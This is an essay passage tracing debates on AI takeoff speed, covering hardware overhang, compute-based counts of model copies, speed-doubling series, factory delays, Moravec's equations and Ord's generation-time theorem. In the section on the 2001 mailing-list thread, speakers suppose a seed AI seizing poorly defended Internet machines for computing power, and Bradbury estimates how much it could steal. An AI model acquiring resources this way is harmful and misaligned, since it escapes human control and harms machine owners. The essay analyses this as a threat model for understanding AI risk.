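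In the model, a shortage of hardware can also end without new hardware. Yudkowsky considered a crude seed AI that needs a hundred times the power of the human brain and still runs at "glacial speeds". If it rewrites itself to be as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence takes up only 1% of the computer, and the other 99% is free for more speed, more copies or new abilities. So the decade or more of warning in the shortage example depends on neither the machine nor its programmers finding a much more efficient version of the program in that time.

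In Yudkowsky's opposite example, human programmers write such efficient code that the seed AI reaches human level on a tenth of the brain's computing power. It then has no spare computing power and might find no further improvements to make. Yudkowsky thought it could stay at human level for years, ten at most, through two or three doublings of computing power. He and More were closer here than their conclusions suggest, since a ten-year pause at human level is not an immediate jump.

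### Hanson's reply from history

Yudkowsky posted extracts to the Extropians as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998) on 7 September, and Hanson replied the next day. Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions rested on, if not on a comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. He wrote that humans have long been improving themselves, and that they make the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder by the time people are better at making them. He added that most growth comes from many small improvements, made across a whole economy rather than by a single creature improving itself alone. Hanson saw no reason to expect an isolated seed AI to find a long series of big, easy improvements when nobody else had.

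Yudkowsky answered that progress in AI had come from a few breakthroughs with long gaps between them. In *Singularity* (1998), posted on 10 September, Hanson proposed a test. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as the experts. Hanson thought this was plainly false, so the experts must have known many smaller things as well. Yudkowsky wrote most of the page that evening, with a sentence or so each for EURISKO, neural networks and three other systems. He compared them to general relativity, whose central idea fits into two sentences that take years to understand. The comparison supports Hanson's point, because if the sentences take years to understand, the page is not enough.

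Hanson also argued that history contains sudden changes in growth rates but not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years, even if some breakthrough let them multiply faster than their predecessors. An economy that suddenly switched from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month would still take ten months to grow a thousandfold, which would give people more warning than a thousandfold increase that happened at once. Hanson accepted that growth rates might rise again, but he thought this gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

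Yudkowsky answered that history was the wrong comparison. Evolution made humans smarter, but smarter humans did not improve evolution, whereas a self-improving AI would use its added intelligence to improve itself further. He wrote this as *y'* = *P*(*y*), meaning that intelligence *y* grows at a rate that depends on *y*. He added that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow this equation, which he meant only to show what was wrong with the analogies.

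He was right that a program rewriting its own code has no close precedent in history. But the equation allows slow growth, because *P*(*y*) can be small, or can shrink as the easy improvements run out. Hanson never claimed that a singularity was impossible. Later that month he explained that its supporters had not clearly defined it or made a coherent case for it. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated that historical trends might bring very fast economic growth in about a century and a half, or earlier if a new technology greatly raised the return on investment.

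### "Either way": the May 2001 thread

In May 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list that many people, himself included, thought the idea of a "Slow Singularity" was silly. Spike Jones, another subscriber, asked whether the computers of 2001 wouldn't be too weak for anything but a slow takeoff if somebody created a seed AI that year.

Yudkowsky replied that there would be no "Slow Singularity" whether or not the available computing power was enough for a hard takeoff. If it was enough, the AI would soon become superintelligent. He thought that the Internet, much of it poorly defended against intruders, already had enough. If there was too little, the AI would just "hum around" without much effect on society.

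Bradbury, who had argued in 2000 for building brain functions into chips, estimated how much computing power the AI could steal. He assumed that a human mind needs at least 10^16 operations a second and that the Internet had 10^10 machines, each performing 10^9 operations a second. His count of machines was generous, since it exceeded the number of people alive. The AI would have to take over one machine in a thousand to run a single human-level mind, and Bradbury doubted that it could, because most machines were behind firewalls. Even if it succeeded, it would have no capacity left to make varied copies of itself and discard the failures, so it could improve only slowly.

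Six weeks earlier, in *Human-level software crossover date* (2001), Yudkowsky had given a much lower estimate of the computing power needed. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 200 million small procedures every hundredth of a second, at about 20 instructions each, or 4 × 10^11 instructions a second. At that rate, the same stolen machines could run 25,000 human-level minds rather than one. He warned that an AI's software would not resemble the brain's, so neither estimate is a good guide to what a real seed AI would have needed.

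Finney raised a different difficulty, that an AI might need the Internet's power to become superhuman but might have to be superhuman already to redesign itself to run there. The Internet is a very awkward computer because messages between its machines are slow compared with the machines themselves, and only a small fraction of known problems divide up well enough to run on it. Finney credited Yudkowsky with a possible solution, in which the AI would need superhuman ability only at designing software, so "an idiot savant super-coder AI" might manage it.

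Yudkowsky granted that an AI could get stuck in this way, and wrote that there would then be no singularity until somebody could buy a big enough supercomputer. He considered this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. If the software improved steadily, the AI would first be able to take off using the whole Internet, then a month or two later on the fastest supercomputer, and a month or two after that on whatever machine its programmers had used.

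The claim that nothing lies between a sudden takeoff and a long stay near human level is the weak part of the argument. A human-level machine running at a tenth of human speed could do five weeks' worth of human thinking a year, which would be useful but too slow for a sudden takeoff. If only hardware improved, the machine would take ten years to reach ten times human speed. Yudkowsky's own 1998 model allowed for a machine that stays at human level for up to ten years. In 2001 he described the slow path as human-equivalent AI that stays in about the same place for fifty years. A fifty-year plateau is easier to dismiss than a transition of five or ten years, which his argument did not rule out.

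### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In October 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) in Munich. The paper considers what follows if software is the bottleneck. It starts from an argument, made by Moravec, Vinge and others, that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and the software will probably follow within another two.

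It is doubtful that cheap hardware would lead to the necessary software. According to Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk, hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg suggested that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

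Shulman and Sandberg asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level AI appeared. If software is easy, researchers will build the AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. It will use nearly all their hardware, leaving little room for more copies, and later progress will be limited by how fast hardware grows. If software is hard, hardware will have kept improving for years after matching the brain, and the AI will start with a large surplus of hardware, or overhang. Someone who thinks software is easy should therefore expect an early and gradual takeoff, and someone who thinks it is hard should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

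Hanson's view of progress suggests how hardware and software could arrive together. Suppose software improves through many small insights, each of which slightly reduces the computing power that a human-level program needs, and researchers run every new version on the biggest computer they have. The first version to think at human level and human speed then appears when the requirement has fallen to what that computer can do. Whatever the year, that version uses the whole machine, so there is no overhang. A large overhang requires a program that does not work on any available computer until somebody finds a missing idea, and then needs only a small fraction of one computer's power.

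Other writers repeated the case for a sudden start. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, in which case the first AIs might think far faster than humans. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes AIs copied across cheap computers until they outnumber people, each perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster than a human.

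In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the overhang one part of a more general account of takeoff speed. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He modelled the speed like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

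Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Twice the effort on a problem half as hard makes the system improve four times as fast. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because the system's owners can improve it just by giving it more computers. So does a "content overhang", the stock of human writing available to the AI once it can read. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not exclude a slow one.

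Members of the reading group asked why anyone would have left these advantages unused. If hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already have bought a lot of it for the less able versions. If reading the Internet makes a system smarter, they will have had earlier versions read it. One participant suggested that less able systems might be unable to use such resources until they cross some threshold, but conceded that the threshold itself would then need explaining.

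### Training costs far more than running

Language models have largely confirmed the doubts about unused resources, because their developers train them on much of the Internet's text and use as many chips as they can get. An overhang appeared anyway, for a reason close to Brown's point that in genetic programming, finding a program can take much more computing than running it.

Developers create a language model by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text, while running the finished model takes two operations per parameter for every token. With *N* parameters, *D* training tokens and *T* tokens of output:

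- training = 6 × *N* × *D*
- running = 2 × *N* × *T*

Training a model on *D* tokens takes as much computation as generating 3*D* tokens of output, whatever the size of the model. The computation that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, could therefore produce 45 trillion tokens of output.

To turn this into a number of copies, one needs a human thinking speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, so a human thinks at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. If training took 100 days, then the same chips could run about 400,000 copies at human speed:

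45 × 10^12 tokens / (8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 13 tokens a second) ≈ 400,000

This figure is rough, since chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, gives a higher estimate of millions of instances running at once on the hardware used to train a human-level language model.

The *Compute Forecast* also predicts that at the end of 2027, a leading AI company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people working without a break, far more than the thousandfold surplus in the earlier example. This prediction depends on large gains in efficiency by then.

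An estimate for an existing model is smaller. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI could process in a day with GPT-5, and divided by the number a human worker processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The result was about 7 million digital workers, but Epoch AI's summary of the article gives "tens of millions", which shows how rough such estimates are. These workers could do only a narrow set of tasks, so OpenAI had the computing power for a huge workforce before it had a model that could do most jobs.

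This combination fits neither of Shulman and Sandberg's cases. Developers use nearly all the hardware they can afford, as in the early and gradual case, but they can run a great many copies of each new model as soon as it is finished, as in the late and sudden one. Before then, the chips are already in use, divided between research, training and running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this split for five of the largest companies. A company that wants to run hundreds of thousands of copies for its own purposes therefore has to take chips away from customers or from its next model.

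Some people, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in 2023, have argued for developing AI quickly to keep the overhang small. If the most capable systems always need most of the world's computers, they argued, then no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of very fast minds, and society has time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies that finishing a training run frees enough hardware to run many fast copies of the AI, however early developers start. It adds that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same computers, much like the crude seed AI in Yudkowsky's 1998 example. The supplement also points out that Altman later built far more computing hardware, which makes an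 overhang larger.

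## When faster machines design faster machines

With a hardware overhang, the first human-level machines could be fast from the start. They might also speed themselves up by designing better computers. In the 1990s human engineers doubled computing speed about every two years. If the engineers had been programs running on their own chips, each new chip would have made them think faster, and the next one would have arrived sooner. This runaway requires only gains in speed, since the engineers could design every generation of chips without becoming more capable.

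### Two years, one year, six months

In November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *Sites* about his web essay *Staring into the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the essay's central premise in *The Singularity* (2010): "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work."

Suppose that AIs take over chip research at a time when computers run them at human speed. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three:

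2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Each doubling uses up half of the time left before the end of year four, so the total gets ever closer to four years without passing it. At time *t*, measured in years, the AIs' speed relative to a human is about

4 / (4 − *t*)

This curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that speed grows without limit as a fixed date approaches. After ten doublings, the AIs think 1,024 times faster than humans, and the date is 34 hours away. After twenty, they think a million times faster, and the date is two minutes away. By then they have done 40 subjective years of work, as long as human engineers would need for twenty doublings at two years each.

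In December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians in *Whose fault are the infinities?* whether he had been the first to suggest that the growth might go to infinity. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) had already reached an infinity in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, eleven years before the essay, and later writers often credit him with the series. But in Solomonoff's model, the machines become more numerous each year because they get cheaper, and they do not think faster.

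Solomonoff counted human and machine computer scientists together as one community of size *c*, with *c* = 1 at the start. If *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* is the rate of spending on machines, then

- d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the available money can buy machines. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, and one twice as large would halve it every two years.

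With *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys enough machines to equal the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that *c* then becomes infinite after 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and at a hundredth 21.5 years, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He did not expect *c* to actually become infinite, as an infinity in science usually means that the equations are no longer valid. But he thought the community could very probably grow a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. He was least sure that computing would keep getting cheaper, since earlier progress had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

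Solomonoff's model adds parallel copies, while Yudkowsky's series adds serial speed. Both reach an asymptote because Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers helps as much as doubling the speed of each one. That assumption holds only if the researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

### What Yudkowsky meant by it

Hanson told the Extropians in September 1998 that Yudkowsky's passage was the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and then criticised it. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He considered the scenario pessimistic because it left out any gain in intelligence beyond "mere speed". Hanson answered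 that it was still by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages.

Three years later another subscriber, Charles Hixson, put dates on the series. He assumed that computing speed was doubling every 18 months in March 2001 and that each later doubling would take half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to three years, so the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, objected that the series "was a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could begin only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed. After that, he expected the rise to take a couple of weeks rather than a couple of years, because the AI would improve its software and take over more hardware.

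The series does not support that forecast of weeks, which depends on the self-improving software of his 1998 model. Some readers nevertheless took the essay as a prediction for a particular date. Chalmers lists it as forecasting a singularity by 2021, though he adds that Yudkowsky had since marked the page obsolete.

### Using computers and running on them

Chip designers already use computers, so the feedback might have started long ago. Damien Sullivan made this point in the 1998 exchange, describing how an engineer uses one chip to design a faster one, which then helps with the next. Hixson said much the same in 2001, and thought the effect was merely hard to notice early in the curve.

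*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the technology. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling of chip speed would take about seventeen months instead of eighteen, because the speed of their computers did not limit the engineers' progress. But if the engineers were uploads running on those computers, chips six doublings ahead would make all their work 64 times faster. One reader objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of older machines would be enough, but said he did not work at Intel and could not be sure.

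Yudkowsky also worked out what would happen if chip technology stalled. Suppose the uploads go ten subjective years without finding a way to make faster chips. If they are already running at 64 times human speed, only 57 days pass for everyone else. The stall stops the runaway only if it is permanent.

Other Extropians doubted that computers were getting faster in the way the series required. Eugene Leitl complained in 1996 that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. In 1999 Ken Clements reminded the list that a computer doesn't get faster after someone buys it. AIs doing research therefore gain nothing from a better design until somebody has manufactured the chips and moved the AIs onto the new machines.

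### Half a year in the factory

Suppose that 18 months of the first two-year round go into designing the chips and six months into making them. The designing speeds up as the designers do, but the factory still needs six months however fast they think. Round *n* then takes

0.5 + 1.5 / 2^(*n* − 1) years

| Round | Speed afterwards | Length with no factory delay | Total so far | Length with half a year in the factory | Total so far |
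|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 years | 1.25 years | 3.25 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 0.875 years | 4.1 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 0.69 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years | 0.503 years | 8 years |

The rounds get shorter but never fall below half a year, so their sum has no limit and the asymptote disappears. After the first few rounds, speed doubles about every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth at four times the human engineers' rate. Twenty doublings take 13 years, compared with 40 years for the human engineers and just under four for AIs with no factory delay.

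Any fixed delay, however short, has the same effect. If robots cut the time in the factory to a day, computing speed would approach one doubling a day. That growth would still be exponential, but too fast to be reassuring. In his 2008 version, Yudkowsky avoided the problem by supposing that the uploads' robots and sensors speed up along with their chips.

By the tenth round, the designers think 512 times faster than humans. They finish their design in about 26 hours and then wait six months for the factory, which for them is 256 years. They could spend that time planning an improvement much larger than a doubling, so growth might be faster than exponential even with the delay.

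### How quickly the machines must speed up

In the original series each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last. A runaway is still possible if the improvements get smaller with each generation. Suppose there is no factory delay and the first generation takes two years. If generation *n* is *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. If generation *n* is only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A thousand generations then take about 15 years and a million take about 29.

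Moravec looked for the dividing line. According to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he found that an asymptote requires generation *n* to be faster than the first by a factor that grows more quickly than

*n* × log *n* × log log *n* × …

A speed-up of *n* × log *n* is therefore slightly too slow, while *n* × (log *n*)² is enough.

Moravec's short note *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) reaches this threshold through equations for continuous growth. Moravec supposed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their total computing power. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, which makes computing power infinite in a finite time. He then judged this assumption too optimistic, because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete. If computing power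 rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises as the square of knowledge, it again becomes infinite in a finite time. The square would apply if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge, so the two together can cause a runaway that neither would cause alone.

Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the problem as

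d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*

With *p* = 1, *x* grows exponentially. With any larger *p*, *x* reaches an asymptote at a finite time, though that time is far off if *p* is only slightly above 1. Starting from *x* = 1, the asymptote comes at *t* = 1 if *p* is 2, and at *t* = 100 if *p* is 1.01. Moravec also found an intermediate case. When the right-hand side is *x* × (1 + log *x*), *x* grows as a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets produces an asymptote again.

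Observers could not easily tell exponential growth from growth slightly faster than exponential. By *t* = 10, the exponential has grown about 22,000-fold and the curve with *p* = 1.01 about 38,000-fold. A small error in measuring the starting growth rate could hide the difference.

Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. In a passage that survives as a quotation in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), he predicted diminishing returns, and further losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Brown replied that diminishing returns would not set in soon, because engineers can get around physical limits on computing in many different ways. He compared this work to making factories more efficient, which leaves more room for new approaches than making aeroplanes faster. Moravec's equations cannot settle the disagreement, because he assumed the relation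 between knowledge and speed in writing them.

### Generation time

Ord's paper combines the factory delay and Moravec's threshold in one result. He defines generation time as the time a feedback loop takes to get from one system to its improved successor. Ord criticizes Moravec's equations for having no generation time, since in continuous growth every gain immediately starts to produce further gains. He makes the same criticism of recent economic models of AI research.

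In Ord's model, round *n* takes a time *T*ₙ and raises the system's capability by an amount Δ*A*ₙ. Here "capability" can be any measure of the system's performance, including plain computing speed. Ord proves that the curve has a vertical asymptote if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times *T*ₙ add up to a finite total.
- The gains Δ*A*ₙ add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, the system can complete only finitely many rounds before any given date, so its total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, the system's improvement never exceeds that total, however many rounds it completes. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, the system completes infinitely many rounds by a certain date and passes every level.

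Yudkowsky's series meets both conditions, since its rounds total four years and the speed gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have no limit. If each round also needs half a year in the factory, the total time is no longer finite, and larger gains cannot make up for that. If the designers used their long waits so well that successive half-year rounds multiplied speed by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the time needed for one doubling would fall towards zero. There would still be only two rounds a year, so speed would be finite at every date, although it would have grown nine billion billion times after three years. Ord therefore warns against using doubling time to look for an asymptote, because it combines the length of a round with the size of the gain.

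He shows how sharp the division is by comparing two loops. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 units and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Only the second loop has an asymptote, even though its gains are tiny.

The same example shows that an asymptote can matter little in practice. If both loops start at a capability of 1, the one without an asymptote reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, in about two units of time. The one with an asymptote takes about 100.6 units to reach the same number, and at 99 units its total gain is only about 415. Ord's theorem classifies curves by where they end, but real machines would run into physical limits long before that.

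Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Some feedback loops in AI take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold (the software that prompts it and gives it tools). Designing a better way to train a model takes months. Replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips would take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops supply new ones.

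He therefore considers it plausible that AI progress would pass through several phases. It would begin at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers. Progress would speed up as machines took over the work and shortened each round, then settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit on capability. In the factory example, the growth of computing speed follows the middle of this path, rising from one doubling every two years to almost two a year.

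A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that an asymptote lies ahead. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite at every date. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were still getting shorter. He does not treat the lack of an asymptote as a sign of safety. If AI made research ten times faster and no faster than that, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

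### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Even if computing speed rose toward infinity in a finite time, ability would not have to. Ord notes that an AI with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at tasks that no program can reliably score, because much recent training depends on answers that a computer can check.

Chalmers had already separated the two kinds of runaway. In a speed explosion, faster machines design faster machines, and in Good's intelligence explosion, more intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. Chalmers called these logically independent, since either could happen without the other. He also stipulated that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. (In a footnote he mentioned a "population explosion" of AI researchers, which is closer to what Solomonoff had modelled.)

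Chalmers thought gains in speed and intelligence work well together. In his example, each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many generations therefore fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

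The extra speed makes every generation after the first arrive sooner, but does not change how intelligent each one is. Ten generations of 10% gains make a machine about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence has a scale on which such percentages mean anything. If speed doubles with each generation, as Chalmers assumes, the ten generations take just under four years, or eight with the half-year factory delay. If the machines never get faster, the ten generations take 20 years, and intelligence grows exponentially at 10% every two years.

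The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked who would notice a speed explosion. He imagined a simulated world full of intelligent programs, such as uploaded humans. If its owners use extra computing power to speed up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because their thoughts and their surroundings speed up together. A simulated train journey takes as long by their clocks as it did before. Only an inhabitant who could observe the outside world would see a difference, because the people there would look "slower (but not dumber)". If the simulation's speed grew without limit within a finite amount of outside time, the inhabitants could live through an endless future while the outside world seemed to them to come to a halt.

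Outsiders would see the reverse. They could record events in the simulated world and replay them in slow motion until their equipment could no longer keep up. Hutter expected that they would eventually be unable to tell whether they were watching intelligence, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He concluded that both insiders and outsiders might fail to observe an intelligence explosion.

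His argument shows that uniform acceleration does not make the inhabitants more capable, but the acceleration still matters to people outside their world. If the inhabitants would cure a disease after 1,000 subjective years, running their world 1,000 times faster would give people outside the cure in one calendar year instead of 1,000.

The chip designers do not live in a uniformly accelerated world either, because their factory runs at its old pace. Hutter, who considered this kind of case separately, expected an agent to make better decisions if it sped up and its surroundings did not, because it could think for longer about each thing it observed. But it would also get less new information per hour of thinking, which may limit how much the extra thought can achieve. Designers who wait 256 subjective years for a test chip would have plenty of time to refine their theories but very few results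 to check them against.

How much extra speed helps also depends on the problem. Hutter's simplest example is a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. The perfect strategy is easy to learn, and a player who knows it cannot improve, even with unlimited speed. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far more computing power than anyone could build, so chess programs can keep improving for a very long time as they get faster.

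## Whether enough speed can make up for a less able mind

A chess program plays better when it runs faster because its programmers gave it a way to search through lines of play that can use any amount of extra time. A mind without such a method might gain nothing from speed. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to a single human insight if a dog's mind ran very fast. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take about nine hours. Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no, but he gave no argument.

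The history of real dogs doesn't show whether enough speed could make up for a dog's less able mind. Dogs have lived beside people for more than ten thousand years and none has learned to read. But each died within about twenty years and could pass on almost nothing it had learned, so one dog with a thousand years of memories might do better.

Sandberg told the Extropians in October 1997 that speeding up a mind increases only its "quantitative" intelligence, the number of problems it solves in a given time. Its "qualitative" intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, stays the same, so an uploaded dog remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. This follows if the dog could never find the solutions, but if it is only very slow to find them, extra speed would let it do so. The dispute is therefore over whether less able minds can never solve some problems or just take longer to solve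 them.

### General relativity, given unlimited time

In June 1996 the Extropians debated whether someone of normal or slightly below normal intelligence could ever reach a genius's insights. Finney wrote a year later that he had said no. He believed that average people would not come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He had proposed giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, though he thought it might be difficult to prevent cheating.

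Finney's test would be more informative if people failed it. If they could not solve puzzles that others solve in minutes, even with extra time, then the two groups would differ in more than speed. Success would be weaker evidence that they could eventually discover something like general relativity. Einstein had to work out which question to ask, whereas a test puzzle comes with all the necessary information and has an answer somebody already knows.

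Other subscribers had a higher opinion of the average person's potential. Damien Sullivan agreed that a dog's hardware rules out discovering general relativity, but thought a normal human, or one not far above average, might manage it. He blamed schools for wasting people's potential, and recalled that he had learned calculus in eighth grade because his parents fought for it. Musick, in *EDUCATION*, argued that geniuses owe their ability to years of constant mental exercise, and that nearly everyone could do the same with enough determination, though he admitted he did not know how to produce it. If Sullivan and Musick are right, many people could do far more than they do now, but they would need good teaching and strong motivation as well as time.

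Hanson (1996), in *What is Intelligence?*, questioned whether minds differ in anything besides speed and knowledge. He wrote that a brain can be sped up or given better concepts without changing its intelligence. He suggested that people may be smart mostly because of what they know and how fast they think. In that case, a fast mind with access to a library could eventually catch up with any other. He added that redesigning the hardware of minds would then bring one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns. He offered this only as a possibility, and allowed that there might be a "basic intelligence" that is hard to improve.

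### Twenty poodles and a tape

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. His answer relied on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on a long tape, one at a time. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine after reading a description of it from the tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any mechanical procedure.

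A patient person with enough scrap paper can follow the same rules by hand. If a superintelligence works by a mechanical procedure, then a person can carry out that procedure too, and a fast enough person can finish it quickly. Bostrom set aside the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that brains do something no computer can. He then gave a recipe for getting the same result from dogs:

1. Train twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output.
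2. Upload their brains to a "Jupiter brain", an imaginary computer the size of a giant planet.
3. Have the virtual dogs run along a virtual tape with the instructions written on one side, so that they don't have to remember them.
4. Accept whatever output most of the dogs give, and deliver a virtual electric shock to any dog that disagrees. The dogs will get bored and make mistakes, but not all at the same moment.
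5. Use the dogs to run a "universal intelligence algorithm", or to simulate the brain of a human genius.

Finney replied that this was not a very interesting answer, because Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program, which would run much better directly on the computer than on a pack of dogs. Finney also denied that the dogs would be the superintelligence, a point he borrowed from critics of the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

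Yudkowsky made the same objection that evening, more bluntly. He wrote that the program is either intelligent or not, whether a human, a dog or a computer performs the steps. His answer to Bostrom's opening question was yes if intelligence means "exaflops", a measure of raw computing speed, and no if it means smartness. The next day Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and called his own message, which he had posted to start a discussion, "rather silly".

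The poodles would also be extraordinarily slow. Suppose they perform one step a second, and each step achieves as much as one operation on an ordinary computer, which is generous. If human thought takes 10^14 operations a second, as Moravec estimated, the poodles would need about three million years to produce one second of it. In a thousand years, the time Vinge allowed his dog, they would produce a third of a millisecond. A person with pencil and paper would do little better. Universality means that the computation can be done given unlimited time and tape, but it doesn't limit how much of either is needed.

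Finney asked whether, if a genie sped up someone's mind a million times, that person would be a superintelligence when using "his own native reasoning powers". Bostrom said yes, provided that the person was motivated, had learned a universal intelligence algorithm, and could somehow avoid being driven mad by such slow senses. But someone who has learned that algorithm no longer relies on native reasoning, so Bostrom did not answer Finney's question.

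### Finding the program

Bostrom thought it might be easy to find a program that would make an arbitrarily powerful computer superintelligent. He suggested that anyone of normal intelligence who knew some programming could learn how to do it in less than a week. The method might fit on the back of an envelope, perhaps as a simple learning rule for a neural network, and a smart person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He supposed that nobody had done so because the algorithm would be too inefficient to be practical. If he was right, enough speed could replace nearly all of the programmer's cleverness.

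A year earlier, Finney had asked the list what they would do with an infinitely fast computer with infinite memory. The few who replied thought they could program it to be intelligent within days. Finney was sceptical because he could not think of a good first program to write. One might start with Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation in which small programs reproduce and compete, and wait for something clever to evolve. Finney expected this to produce a confusing mix of parasites that would take years to study. It might even contain minds as intelligent as humans that the computer's owner would not recognise.

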